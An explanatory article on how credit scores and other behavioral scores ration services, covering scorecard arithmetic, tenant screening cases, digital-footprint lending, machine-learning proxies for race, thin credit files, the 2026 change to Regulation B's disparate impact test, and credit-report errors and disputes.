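# What credit scoring regulation teaches about AI systems that ration services by behavior

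## How a behavioral score rations a service

A behavioral score is a number, rank or label that predicts what a person will do, based on records of what they have done. The best-known example is the credit score, which estimates how likely a borrower is to repay. The American firm Fair, Isaac and Company, now FICO, began selling scoring systems to lenders in the 1950s. FICO scores run from 300 to 850. Landlords, insurers, employers, ride-hailing companies and welfare offices also score people to ration services, which here means deciding who gets a service, at what price, how fast or with how much checking.

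Credit has the longest legal history of these fields. For about fifty years, US statutes have covered the reasons lenders give for denials, the correction of errors, the use of old records and the permitted uses of credit data, so credit offers evidence on rules that other fields are only now debating.

### Records, outcome, weights and cutoff

*Scoring the European citizen in the AI era* (Genicot, 2025) describes how a developer builds a credit score. The developer collects records of past borrowers, separates those who repaid from those who did not, and looks for characteristics that distinguish the two groups. The developer then weights each characteristic by how closely it is associated with repayment. A new applicant's score is the sum of the weights for their characteristics. If the score falls below a cutoff, the lender refuses the applicant or offers worse terms.

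People make choices at every step of building a credit score, including what it predicts. Sinay, Jiang and Jennings (2025), in *Cubic Ridge Regression for Scaling Machine Learning Credit Risk Scores*, counted a loan as good if it was at least 18 months old and had never run more than 30 days late. They counted it as bad if it ran 60 or more days late in its first 18 months, or if the lender wrote it off. A loan that ran 45 days late at worst and was not written off was neither. A lender that defined good and bad loans differently would get different scores for the same borrowers.

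The weights usually take the form of points. *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (Poretschkin, 2026) includes part of a sample scorecard. An applicant who has never paid 30 to 59 days late gets 8 points, one who has done so once loses 13, and one who has done so twice or more loses 29. Monthly income counts for less. An applicant with an income of up to 3,000 loses 4 points, and one with 10,000 or more gets 5. An applicant whose income is missing gets 2 points, while one with an income of 6,000 gets none. The points reflect what went with repayment in past data, and the method doesn't require them to match common sense or what applicants deserve.

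The points normally come from a logistic regression, a statistical method that treats the logarithm of the odds of repayment as a weighted sum of the applicant's characteristics. Developers often prepare the characteristics with a measure called weight of evidence. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) defines it as the logarithm of a ratio, the share of all repayers who fall in a given band divided by the share of all defaulters who do. If 40% of repayers and 20% of defaulters have no late payments, the weight of evidence for that band is ln(0.40/0.20), or about 0.69. According to the paper, this preparation helps keep the item-by-item breakdown that regulators require of a scorecard.

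### The scorecard formula

Lenders find raw log odds awkward to work with, so they convert them to a friendlier scale:

score = offset + factor × ln(odds of repayment)

Suppose a lender sets a score of 600 to mean odds of 30 to 1, or 30 borrowers who repay for each one who defaults, and every 20 extra points to mean double the odds. The score is then an offset plus a factor times the natural logarithm of the odds. Doubling the odds adds ln 2, about 0.693, to the logarithm, so the factor is 20/0.693, or about 28.9. The logarithm of 30 is about 3.40, so the offset is 600 − 28.9 × 3.40, or about 502.

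The lender then sets the cutoff at the score where it expects to break even. If it earns 10 on a repaid loan and loses 90 on a default, that happens when 10p = 90(1 − p), where p is the probability of repayment. This gives p = 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, which corresponds to a score of about 565 points.

| Score | Odds of repayment | Probability of repayment | Average result per loan |
|---|---|---|---|
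| 540 | 3.75 to 1 | 78.9% | −11.1 |
| 560 | 7.5 to 1 | 88.2% | −1.8 |
| 580 | 15 to 1 | 93.8% | +3.8 |
| 600 | 30 to 1 | 96.8% | +6.8 |
| 620 | 60 to 1 | 98.4% | +8.4 |

The lender turns away an applicant with 560 points, although 88 of every 100 such applicants would repay. The refusal is rational for the lender and wrong about most of the people it affects. The cutoff also moves with the price. If the lender charged enough to earn 15 on a repaid loan, it would break even at odds of 6 to 1, about 554 points, and could accept people whom it now refuses. (This assumes that the higher price does not itself cause defaults.)

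The scale is a convention. The software function documented in *Scaling the probabilities* assigns 600 points to odds of 50 to 1 by default, so the same score means a safer borrower there than in the example above. A score can also fail to match the odds it is meant to represent. Sinay and colleagues wanted 650 points to mean odds of 4.7 to 1, but when they converted their model's output with the usual straight-line method, borrowers near 650 had odds of 6.6 to 1. A curved conversion came much closer, at 4.3 to 1.

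### Ways of rationing

A score can ration a service in at least five ways:

- The provider refuses people below the cutoff.
- The provider charges them more. Sellers outside lending now set personal prices too, and Smith (2026), in *National Fair Housing Alliance and The Leadership Conference Lead Coalition of 27*, reports that 27 organizations asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, to ban the practice outright in September 2026.
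- The provider sets a lower limit. Citron and Pasquale (2014), in *The Scored Society*, cite a 2008 FTC case against the card company CompuCredit, which had cut customers' credit on the basis of an undisclosed behavioral score. The score penalized people for paying for things such as marriage counseling with their cards.
- The provider serves them later, or matches them with different staff.
- The provider checks them more closely. France's health ministry designed a system called GAMIN in 1970 to pick out infants at risk of disability from medical certificates and facts such as the parents' occupation. Genicot notes that a flag could lead to compulsory referral to special education, and that the poorest families were likelier to receive one.

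Tenant screening is the best-documented commercial case outside lending and insurance. Housing advocates cited by Shelterforce (2025) estimate the US market at roughly 2,000 companies and more than $1.3 billion. Many of these companies' products give the landlord only a score or a yes-or-no recommendation, without a reason. The National Consumer Law Center (2025) reports that landlords automatically reject applicants based on these scores or recommendations alone.

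A management company rejected Mary Louis's rental application because her tenant screening score fell below its cutoff. The screening company SafeRent gave her 324 points, and the management company required 443, according to *Landmark case challenges AI in housing*, a repost of reporting by The Guardian. *AI + Tenant Screening*, by The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, reports that Louis had a housing voucher to help pay the rent and a recommendation from a landlord of 17 years. SafeRent's lawyers argued that the company could not be liable for discrimination because landlords made the final decision. The judge refused to dismiss the claims on that ground, Fortune (2024) reports, and SafeRent settled for $2.275 million. It also agreed to stop showing its score in certain cases, including for applicants with vouchers.

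SafeRent's argument depends on landlords weighing the score against everything else in the file. Georgetown Law's *The Discriminatory Impacts of AI-Powered Tenant Screening Programs* describes a behavioral study with simulated reports in which landlords relied mainly on the score, even though the underlying records often held vital context, such as a court's dismissal of an eviction suit. The study did not use real applications, but its finding is consistent with the automatic refusals that the National Consumer Law Center describes. Litigation continues, and MLex's *In US tenant algorithm suits, progress in DC court contrasts with federal* lists a suit over the screening company RentGrow, under Washington, DC, consumer law, as due to advance in 2026.

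Ride-hailing companies can ration without refusing anyone. *Uber's record on safety is clear* (Nilles, 2025) describes Safety Risk Assessed Dispatch, Uber software that estimates the risk of pairing a particular driver and rider. If a new rider asks for a late-night trip in a nightlife area, the software may favor drivers with long experience of such trips and good feedback. Nilles, who heads safety for Uber in the Americas, credits the software with a 10% cut in the rate of reported sexual assault and misconduct. This is the company's own figure, and Nilles does not explain how Uber arrived at it.

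Nilles also concedes that the software cannot reliably predict whether a given trip will end in an incident. The most serious reports concern about one trip in 5 million, so nearly every pairing that the software rates as risky would have been harmless. Steel's New York Times investigation, *Flagged for sexual misconduct, many Uber drivers stay on the road*, found that Uber kept many drivers on after riders had complained about them, and that some of these drivers were later accused of serious sexual assault. This suggests that Uber made poor use of the records it already had.

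### What machine learning adds

In a traditional scorecard, a person chooses the form of the calculation and the data determine only the numbers in it. Poretschkin orders other methods by how much more the data determine. In a decision tree, the data also determine which questions matter and in what order. In a neural network, they also determine the features from which the network computes its result.

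Machine learning lets lenders use many more inputs. The World Bank lists real-time transactions, attitudes, behavior and network indicators among the inputs of newer credit scores. Much of this is alternative data, meaning inputs beyond a person's borrowing record, such as phone use, shopping or device type. It can help people who have never borrowed, but it also makes it easier for a model to infer traits that nobody entered. The World Bank gives the example of past credit limits, which still reflect a time when lenders judged applicants by sex and marital status. A credit limit can therefore act as a proxy, an input that predicts partly because it stands in for something else.

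When a model keeps updating, a test or an explanation may describe a version that is no longer in use. Citron and Pasquale suggest that credit bureaus, the companies that collect borrowing records, could rerun old versions to show applicants how a decision would have affected their scores on past dates.

Many machine-learning scores are also opaque to the people who use them. Sinay and colleagues trained a model on about 117,000 loans and converted its output to resemble an ordinary credit bureau score. Lending staff see a familiar three-digit number, without a list of points to add up. The World Bank observes that regulators mostly do not examine how lenders design these algorithms, because they consider the task too technical.

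### Five legal tools

The US Congress passed the Fair Credit Reporting Act in 1970, out of worry that growing databases could harm people without their knowledge. Citron and Pasquale describe the bargain behind it: credit bureaus took on duties of accuracy and received immunity from defamation law in return. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act followed in 1974, and a federal rule called Regulation B applies it to scoring. Together these laws supply five tools:

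- Companies may supply a consumer report, meaning information about a person for decisions on credit, insurance, jobs or housing, only for purposes that the law permits.
- Reporting companies must follow reasonable procedures to make reports as accurate as possible, and people may inspect their files and dispute errors.
- A lender that refuses someone or gives worse terms must send an adverse action notice, a statement of its reasons.
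- Lenders may not count certain grounds, such as race, religion, sex or receipt of public assistance, against an applicant.
- Reporting companies must drop most negative records after seven years, and bankruptcies after ten.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 governs reports that one company supplies to another, so it largely does not cover a firm that scores its own customers from its own dealings with them. Citron and Pasquale write that data brokers, companies that trade in personal information, sell scores for non-credit uses so that they stay outside the act.

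### Whether to score at all

The general case for scoring starts from scarcity. A hospital with fewer ventilators than patients cannot give everyone an equal share, and few people would want it to auction the ventilators. Somebody has to rank the patients, and a score at least ranks them by fixed criteria. Services that promise everyone the same service often ration too, through waiting times. On this view, critics should compare a score with the decision that would replace it, and regulators should then address any risk the software adds. The replacement decision may come from a tired or prejudiced official who keeps no record of the reasons.

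This argument is strong for ventilators and weaker for apartments, because price already allocates apartments and the landlord's score mainly protects the landlord from loss. The need to rank people also does not determine which facts a score may use. Even if a lender found that sexual orientation correlates with default, there would still be good reason to forbid its use.

Citron and Pasquale accept that scoring will continue and argue that it needs due process, the procedural fairness that American law requires of government. They concede that the constitutional guarantee does not bind private firms such as FICO, and they want legislators and regulators to apply its values to them. They argue that people should be able to see and correct the data behind a score, and to learn when a company passes the score on. They would also let the FTC inspect the data, the source code and the programmers'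 notes, and run invented cases through the system. They would require a license for scoring in employment, insurance and health care.

In a study of 500,000 files, 29% of consumers had scores at least 50 points apart at the three main US credit bureaus. On the scale of the worked example, 50 points is more than a fivefold difference in the odds. The study has been cited as evidence that scores are arbitrary, but part of the gap may arise because the bureaus do not all hold the same records.

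Credit bureaus object that openness would help people manipulate their scores. Citron and Pasquale agree that some signals would lose their value if everyone knew about them, but they see no reason to hide the system from the FTC or from experts bound to confidentiality. Outside access also matters to the argument from scarcity, because outsiders cannot tell whether a score is better than the official it replaces if only the scoring company can test it.

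## How well credit scores predict, and for whom

The Fair and Accurate Credit Transactions Act of 2003 told the Federal Reserve Board to find out whether credit scores predict default, whether they had widened access to credit, and whether they worked against groups that discrimination law protects. Credit records don't include race, and federal law generally bars lenders from asking about it except on mortgage applications. For the *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007), Board staff therefore matched the credit records of 301,536 anonymous people to demographic data from the Social Security Administration. They took each person's score in June 2003 and checked who fell seriously behind on a debt over the next 18 months.

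### Prediction within each group

Scores predicted default in every group the staff examined. Among Black, Hispanic, Asian and white borrowers, and among the old and the young, the share who fell seriously behind dropped as the score rose.

On a scale from 1 to 100, where 50 is the median, Asian people had an average credit score of 54.8, non-Hispanic white people 54.0, Hispanic people 38.2 and Black people 25.6. People under 30 averaged 34.3, and those aged 62 or over averaged 68.1. When the staff took account of age, sex, marital status and neighborhood income, the gap between white and Black people shrank by more than half, and the gap between white and Hispanic people by about three-quarters. The staff could not explain the rest because the data did not include people's own wealth, education or work history.

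Black borrowers, single people and residents of low-income neighborhoods also fell behind on payments more often than other people with the same scores, while Asian borrowers, married people and recent immigrants fell behind less often. Differences in loan terms and interest rates explained almost none of this. A lender with a single cutoff would therefore turn away some recent immigrants who were safer than their scores implied. The Board found that immigrants' scores were too low because their short US credit histories made their files look like those of young people. It suggested that scores also count rent, regular bills and credit records from the home country.

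There was much less evidence on access to credit. The staff concluded that credit had become more available over the previous quarter-century and that scoring had probably helped by making decisions faster, cheaper and more consistent. But lenders had adopted scoring so long ago that little direct evidence of its effects remained. In surveys from 1983 to 2004, the share of families with debt rose in nearly every group, while the differences between groups mostly stayed the same or widened. Deregulation and other new technology arrived in the same years, so the surveys cannot isolate the effect of scoring.

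### A car lender before and after scoring

*The Impact of Information Technology on Consumer Lending* (Einav, Jenkins and Levin, 2009) has the before-and-after comparison that the Federal Reserve lacked. It covers a company that sold used cars on credit to people with low incomes or poor credit records. Most applicants had a FICO score below 600, and almost a third had no bank account. Interest rates averaged close to 30% a year, and borrowers fully repaid fewer than four in ten loans.

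Until June 2001 the company ignored credit bureau records and asked every buyer for a down payment of at least $600. It then began to score applicants and set the minimum down payment by score, up to $1,500 for the riskiest. Einav and colleagues compared sales in 2000 with sales in the year after the change. Profit rose by roughly $1,000 per loan, on loans that averaged about $9,000.

The company earned this money by selling to fewer high-risk applicants and selling better cars to low-risk ones. Before scoring, almost one in four high-risk applicants bought a car. Scoring cut that share by more than half, and defaults among those who still bought fell from 70% to 62%. Low-risk applicants bought about as often as before, but the company let them borrow more and buy better cars. These cars cost the company $431 more on average and sold for $1,125 more, so much of the gain was a higher markup.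 Interest rates stayed near the legal ceiling for everyone.

In this case, scoring did not widen access in the usual sense. The share of all applicants who bought a car fell by about 15%, and low-risk buyers got newer cars and larger debts, not cheaper credit. It is less clear whether the people the company now screened out were worse off, because seven in ten high-risk buyers had been defaulting, and the company usually took the car back when that happened. Einav and colleagues measured the lender's profit but not the customers' welfare.

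The study has no control group, and the economy weakened during the period. Adjusting for local unemployment and house prices made the estimated profit gain per buyer somewhat larger, which suggests that the downturn did not cause the gain.

### Digital footprints

A lender can also score people on data that have nothing to do with borrowing. *On the Rise of FinTechs* (Berg, Burg and colleagues, 2018) studies a German online furniture shop that ships goods first and gives customers 14 days to pay. Customers who ignored three reminders counted as having defaulted. The shop recorded ten facts that any website can collect when people visit and register, such as device type, email provider and time of day. The paper calls these facts a digital footprint and compares them with an ordinary credit bureau score, using about 255,000 purchases by customers who had a bureau score.

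| Customers | Share who defaulted |
|---|---|
| All customers with a bureau score | 0.94% |
| Lowest fifth by bureau score | 2.12% |
| Highest fifth by bureau score | 0.39% |
| Ordered from a desktop computer | 0.74% |
| Ordered from a mobile phone | 2.14% |
| Used Apple's iOS | 1.07% |
| Used Android | 1.79% |
| Email with T-Online, a paid German service | 0.51% |
| Email with Yahoo | 1.96% |
| Ordered at night | 1.97% |
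| Mistyped their own email address | 5.09% |

Combining device and email provider separated customers further. Mac users with a T-Online address defaulted 0.36% of the time, compared with 4.30% for Android users with a Yahoo address. Even so, about 95% of the customers who mistyped their email addresses paid.

Researchers usually compare scoring systems by the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen person who repaid has a better score than a randomly chosen person who defaulted. Suppose three people who repaid had scores of 620, 600 and 560, and two who defaulted had 580 and 540. That makes six pairs of one repayer and one defaulter. The repayer has the higher score in every pair except 560 and 580, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 83%. Random scores would get 50% and perfect ones 100%. The AUC measures only how well a score ranks people, so adding 100 points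 to every score would not change it, even if the scores then implied the wrong odds of repayment.

At the furniture shop, the bureau score had an AUC of 68.3%, the digital footprint alone had 69.6%, and a model using both had 73.6%. Combining them helped because the two were only weakly correlated, at about 10%. Berg and colleagues cite earlier work that treats an AUC of 60% as desirable where lenders know little about applicants and 70% or more as the goal where they know a lot.

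The footprint also worked for people without a bureau score, who made about 6% of the purchases in the full sample and defaulted more often, at 2.5%. On purchases not used to train the model, its AUC was 68.8% for these customers and 68.3% for the others. This is the best evidence here that alternative data could help people whom ordinary scoring cannot assess. But it comes from small, short-term debts in a rich country, with an average order of €318. Also, 10–15% of the defaults were fraud, so the footprint partly predicts fraud rather than inability to pay.

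When the shop started using the footprint in October 2015, it refused to sell on credit to anyone whose predicted default rate exceeded 10%, a limit based on its profit margin. Berg and colleagues report that defaults then fell significantly. The proportion of customers who could buy on credit stayed about the same, but customers with a low bureau score and a good footprint gained access, while those with a middling bureau score and a poor footprint lost it. A person in the second group had done nothing wrong as a borrower and may have lost credit for using an Android phone and a Yahoo email address.

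An iPhone predicts repayment at least partly because iPhone owners tend to have higher incomes. Berg and colleagues cite research that found owning an Apple mobile device to be among the best predictors of being in the top quarter of incomes. The shop can therefore use device type as a proxy for income without asking customers what they earn.

In *When All Data Is Credit Data*, an Oxford doctoral thesis on the United Kingdom, Aggarwal (2023) accepts that alternative data could improve poorer people's access to credit but calls the promise "strictly bounded". Credit, especially unsecured credit, does little to reduce poverty. Lenders could also use finer data to find poorer customers who will put up with high prices, or to make cheap credit more available to people who are already well off. Aggarwal adds that researchers still need to measure which effect dominates.

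### Machine learning in the mortgage market

A more accurate model helps some borrowers and hurts others. Suppose an old model gives two applicants each a 5% chance of default, and a new one gives them 2% and 8%. If the new model is right, the lender gains, the first applicant gets a better offer and the second gets a worse one. If one group has a larger share of people like the second applicant, it does worse on average, although nobody intended this.

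In *Predictably Unequal?*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) used US mortgage data to compare each borrower's predicted default risk under a traditional model and under machine learning. Black and Hispanic borrowers were disproportionately less likely to gain from machine learning. The researchers distinguish two ways this can happen. A flexible model may find real patterns that a simple one misses, such as two circumstances that are harmless separately but risky together. Or it may use the permitted inputs to infer a characteristic the lender left out, such as race, which they call triangulation.

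Fuster and colleagues also estimated how mortgage lenders would respond to predictions made with machine learning. Approvals would probably rise in all groups, but average interest rates could rise for Black and Hispanic borrowers. The researchers calculated these effects rather than observing lenders that had switched. Even so, a regulator who checked only approvals could see progress while the gap in interest rates grew.

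### Thin files

In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) asked whether credit scores are less accurate for some people than for others, and why. They linked the credit records of 50 million Americans to data on mortgages, names and addresses. They inferred minority status from names and addresses, and classed the lowest-earning quarter of applicants as low-income. To include applicants whom lenders had refused, they counted people as defaulting if they fell 90 days behind on another debt, such as a car loan or credit card, within two years of applying.

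In one study, VantageScore 3.0 had an AUC 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for low-income applicants than for richer ones. There are two possible explanations, with very different remedies. The problem might be the model, for example because white borrowers dominate its training data or because the law forbids developers from fitting a separate model for each race. Or credit records might contain less information about some people.

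To test the first explanation, Blattner and Nelson built their own models, from a simple logistic regression to a machine learning model with 219 inputs. They trained separate models for minority and other applicants, which no lender could lawfully do. They also reweighted the data so that each group counted equally. Neither step changed the gap much. The separate models relied on similar inputs in similar ways, so a group-specific model had little to learn.

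Differences in credit records accounted for much more of the gap in accuracy, 46–53%. The score's AUC was 0.72 for people with only one or two accounts on file and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14. Minority applicants were roughly twice as likely as others to have only one or two. Scores also worked less well for people with a past default or without a mortgage on file, and both were more common among minority and low-income applicants. Most of the rest of the gap was among people who had never defaulted. Adding data on payday loans, which often go unreported to the main bureaus, did not narrow it, though Blattner and Nelson had suspected that these loans were part of the reason. They also suggest that poorer and minority borrowers have less stable incomes, which makes a first default harder to predict.

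A less accurate score hurts good borrowers because a sensible lender trusts it less. In the model that Blattner and Nelson use, the lender's estimate of an applicant lies between the score and the average for similar applicants. With a single score it simplifies to:

estimate = average + w × (score − average), where w = spread² / (spread² + noise²)

Here "spread" is the standard deviation of true creditworthiness among applicants, and "noise" is the standard deviation of the score's error. If an applicant scores 620 in a group that averages 560, and the spread is 40 points and the noise 20, then w, the weight on the score, is 0.8 and the estimate is 608. A lender with a cutoff of 600 approves the loan. Blattner and Nelson estimate that the noise is 2.2 times as large for minority applicants. With noise of 44 points, w falls to 0.45 and the estimate to 587, so the lender refuses an applicant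 with the same score. More noise also raises the estimates of people who score below the average, but this rarely helps them because the average is below the cutoff.

Mortgage lenders approved about 35% of minority applicants and more than half of other applicants. Blattner and Nelson calculated that if scores were equally precise for both groups, approvals of minority applicants would rise by 8 percentage points, closing about half of the gap. Nearly half of that increase would come from creditworthy applicants whom lenders had refused. The effect was smaller for low-income applicants. The calculation assumes that the market is competitive and that risk and error follow bell curves. Nobody yet knows how to make sparse credit records as informative as extensive ones.

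Blattner and Nelson also checked for open prejudice in loan decisions. Bank examiners periodically review whether banks lend in poorer neighborhoods, and banks relax their standards just before a review, which let the researchers observe borrowers who had barely qualified. These borrowers defaulted at similar rates, 6.9% for minority borrowers and 6.3% for others. If banks had held minority applicants to a higher standard out of prejudice, the minority borrowers who barely qualified should have defaulted less than the others. The result suggests that much of the harm comes from the credit records, which a rule against biased loan officers would not change.

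When the researchers based the lender's decision on the credit score alone, the difference in wrongful refusals between the groups grew. A rule that made lenders rely only on the score, for consistency, would therefore make matters worse for people with the thinnest credit files.

### Proxies and the two kinds of discrimination

American law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating similar people differently because of a protected characteristic, such as race or sex. A lender that adds 20 points for white applicants commits it. Disparate impact means that a neutral rule falls harder on a protected group without sufficient justification. Kumar, Hines and Dickerson (2022), in *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms*, set out how a disparate impact claim proceeds:

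1. The person suing identifies a specific policy and shows that it has a disproportionate effect on a protected group.
2. The lender may answer that the policy meets a legitimate business need.
3. The person suing may then show that the lender refused to use a less discriminatory alternative.

For the first step, employment cases often use the 80% rule, which compares the success rates of two groups. If lenders approve 35% of one group and 50% of another, the ratio is 70%, which would fail the rule. In lending cases, however, higher courts generally expect a comparison of qualified applicants, because the groups may differ in risk.

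Leaving race out of a model prevents the simplest kind of disparate treatment, but the other inputs can still reveal race. Suppose a group makes up 20% of applicants, and three traits each occur in 60% of its members and 30% of everyone else. An applicant known to have one of the traits has a 33% chance of belonging to the group. If the traits are otherwise unrelated, an applicant with all three has a 67% chance. A model with hundreds of inputs can combine many such weak clues. US regulators have used a similar method to look for discrimination. Because lenders mostly may not record race, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, has estimated it from surnames and addresses.

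The Federal Reserve Board tested how far ordinary credit records act as proxies for race by building its own scoring model with 19 characteristics and then estimating it again with data from only one racial group. An input that predicts repayment only by standing in for race should lose nearly all its weight in the second model, because everyone in the data is of the same race. The scores hardly changed, and the staff concluded that the inputs were not substitutes for race. A similar test for age found that the length of a person's credit history was a limited proxy. That input also predicted repayment among people of the same age, so removing it would have made the model less accurate.

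This test catches only inputs whose predictive power comes from race itself. Suppose that past discrimination left Black families with fewer mortgages, and that having had a mortgage predicts repayment among white people too. A mortgage-history input would pass the test but still lower Black applicants' scores. Kumar and colleagues also see limits in the Board's definition of a proxy. The test's result may not carry over to newer methods either. Blattner and Nelson found that machine-learning models identified minority and low-income applicants from credit records better than a simple model did. They also note that US credit scores leave out income, partly because it correlates with race, and that inputs such as device type could bring income back in.

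The online lender Upstart used applicants' education, a form of alternative data, in its scoring model. In 2017 the CFPB told the company that it did not intend to take enforcement action over the model. In return, Upstart had to report on its lending and on access to credit for underserved groups. Several Democratic senators objected that education data could lead to discrimination against minorities, and advocacy groups complained that the CFPB had not tried to replicate Upstart's own fairness analysis.

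No disparate impact challenge to a conventional credit score has ever succeeded. Kumar and colleagues attribute this partly to officials' broad view of what counts as a business need, and partly to lenders' credible argument that scores give minority applicants more credit than other methods do. Outside the mortgage market, claimants also lack data on applicants' race. The thin-file evidence adds a difficulty at the third step of a claim, where the claimant must identify a less discriminatory alternative that the lender could have used. If neither a separate model for each group nor a better algorithm closes the gap, the claimant may struggle to name one. Better data might be an alternative, but it would first have to be collected.

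### The 2026 change to Regulation B

Regulation B had included the disparate impact standard, under the name "effects test", since 1977. On April 22, 2026, the CFPB published a final rule, effective July 21, 2026, that replaces the test with a statement that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not provide for it. The National Consumer Law Center, which opposes the change, sets out the old and new wording in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*. The rule also narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying, and restricts the credit programs that for-profit lenders may run for disadvantaged groups.

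Under the new rule, neutral criteria can still be illegal if the lender designed or applied them as proxies in order to favor or disadvantage people by a protected characteristic. Liability now depends on the lender's intent rather than on the effects of its criteria. A lender lacks that intent if it chooses an input because it predicts default and does not care that the input also tracks race. Picking neighborhoods in order to keep Black applicants out is still illegal, but someone has to prove that this was the purpose. That proof may be hardest to find with a machine-learning model, because an input can stand in for race without any employee having decided that it should.

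The CFPB's main reason is that Regulation B must match the words of the act, which it holds matters more than people's reliance on the old interpretation. The change also follows an executive order of April 2025 that directed agencies to remove disparate impact from their rules and enforcement.

NCLC replies that regulators and courts had read the act to cover disparate impact for 50 years, under presidents of both parties, and that Congress amended it several times without objecting. Congressional reports from the 1970s show that lawmakers had *Griggs v. Duke Power* in mind, the 1971 Supreme Court case that established disparate impact in employment law. NCLC also points out that the act bans discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics, and argues that *Griggs* approved of the same phrase as a basis for disparate impact claims.

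The dispute is over whether a law must refer to the consequences of an action, and not only to the motive, to cover disparate impact. The Supreme Court applied that test in 2015 when it upheld disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which forbids lenders and landlords to discriminate in housing. The Court relied on the act's phrase about making housing "otherwise" unavailable. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act has no such phrase, which is the CFPB's best argument. History favors the critics, because lower federal courts had accepted disparate impact claims since the 1980s, although the Supreme Court has never decided the question for credit.

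The National Fair Housing Alliance sued in Washington, DC, in May 2026 to have the rule struck down. It argues that the rule contradicts the act, that the CFPB's acting director had no authority to issue it, and that the agency did not properly answer the comments it received. The CFPB received more than 60,000 comments during a 32-day comment period. On October 29, 2026, the National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations filed a second suit in federal court in Massachusetts. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, reports that this suit challenges all three parts of the rule. The plaintiffs' lawyers cite a New York finding that lenders refuse mortgages to applicants of color more often, even after accounting for credit score, income and loan size.

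Borrowers can still bring disparate impact claims over mortgages for now, because the Supreme Court's 2015 decision stands. The US housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its own disparate impact regulation, but that would not change the Fair Housing Act itself. For credit cards, car loans and personal loans, people bringing such a claim must either persuade a federal court to reject the CFPB's reading or use state law. NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong statutes. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders in writing that credit decisions with a disparate impact may be illegal there, and in May 2026 Maryland added a ban on policies with discriminatory effects to its fair housing law. A lender that uses one scoring model nationwide still has reason to test it for disparate impact, because some of its applicants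 live in these states.

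## Wrong records and the right to dispute them

A scoring model that treats every group alike can still lead to someone being wrongly refused if their file contains another person's unpaid bill. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires reporting companies to guard against such mistakes, but it relies heavily on consumers to find the remaining errors.

### From the supplier to the file

About 30,000 lenders, debt collectors, public offices and others send records to the three national credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, according to the FTC's *Report to Congress Under Section 319* (2015). They do so voluntarily. The bureaus hold files on roughly 200 million people.

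A credit bureau has to work out whose file each record belongs in. Social Security numbers are often missing or mistyped, so a bureau may accept a record with the wrong number if the other details match well enough. The law requires bureaus to follow reasonable procedures but not to check each record against the original bill, so a bureau can hold a false record without breaking the law.

Correction then works like this:

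1. The adverse action notice that follows a refusal based on a credit report tells the person about the right to a free copy of the report and the right to dispute it, as the FTC explained to the Senate Commerce Committee. People can also get free reports every year without being refused anything.
2. The person tells the bureau which item is wrong and can attach documents.
3. The bureau has five business days to pass the dispute to the supplier, usually through an industry computer system called e-OSCAR.
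4. The supplier investigates and reports back.
5. The bureau must finish within 30 days of receiving the dispute, or up to 45 if the person sends more information in the meantime. It must correct or delete an item that is wrong or that it cannot verify, and then send the person the result.
6. Someone who still disagrees can add a short statement to the file, complain to the CFPB or sue.

The fourth step is weak because the company that supplied the record usually checks it. If the supplier only compares the dispute with its own database, it will confirm its own mistake. In an Illinois case, a woman says that her card issuer credited back late fees and interest, but her credit report kept showing a growing balance. She accuses all three bureaus of failing to investigate properly. Orrick's *District court allows consumer credit reporting lawsuit to proceed* (2026) reports that a federal court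 refused to dismiss the case. The court has not ruled on whether she is right.

The industry has improved this step. The bureaus' trade association told the FTC that a new version of e-OSCAR gives suppliers the documents people send in, and that lenders must review them before finishing an investigation. By the end of 2013 people could also upload documents online.

By contrast, on May 12, 2025, the CFPB withdrew its circular on what counts as a reasonable investigation, along with guidance on matching records by name alone and on what people may see in their files (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). The duties in the act remain, and the CFPB is still suing one credit bureau over alleged violations. A court had dismissed claims in that suit as filed too late, but in October 2025 it let an amended version continue, according to Orrick's *District court allows CFPB's amended FCRA claims to proceed*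 (2025).

### How many files are wrong

In December 2012 the FTC sent Congress the first national accuracy study to involve consumers, data suppliers, credit bureaus and FICO. Researchers went through all three credit reports by phone with each of 1,001 randomly selected people. When someone spotted an error that could affect a FICO score, the researchers drafted a dispute letter, and the person signed and mailed it. At least eight weeks later, the researchers pulled the reports again and FICO rescored them.

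| Participants | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Took part | 1,001 | 100% |
| Alleged an error that could affect their score | 262 | 26% |
| Had at least one report changed after a dispute | 206 | 21% |
| Had a score change as a result | 129 | 13% |
| Moved into a better risk tier | 52 | 5% |

Most errors did little damage. Of the 129 people whose scores changed, nine had their scores fall, and more than half had a change of less than 20 points. The 5% in the last row matter most, because lenders set prices by risk tier and these people might have qualified for a cheaper car loan. If the same share applied to everyone with a file, that would be about 10 million people.

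The true figure could be higher or lower. The FTC counted an error as confirmed only if a bureau changed the report. Another 56 people disputed items and got no changes, and 109 got only some of the changes they asked for. But some changed records may have been accurate, since a bureau must also delete items it cannot verify. Few people accepted the invitation (2% to 7% in the score bands for which the FTC gives figures), although the researchers adjusted their invitations to get a representative mix of scores. An industry-funded study from 2011 reported a lower error rate, partly because it counted reports rather than people. Counting people makes more sense here, since lenders often look at all three reports.

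In more than 80% of disputes over debt collection accounts, consumers said the debt belonged to someone else. They said the same in about 35% of disputes over ordinary credit accounts. The study could not show whether the supplier or the bureau had made the mistake.

A year later the FTC checked whether corrections had lasted. Researchers pulled new reports for 202 of the people whose files had changed, and a deleted item had come back for only two of them.

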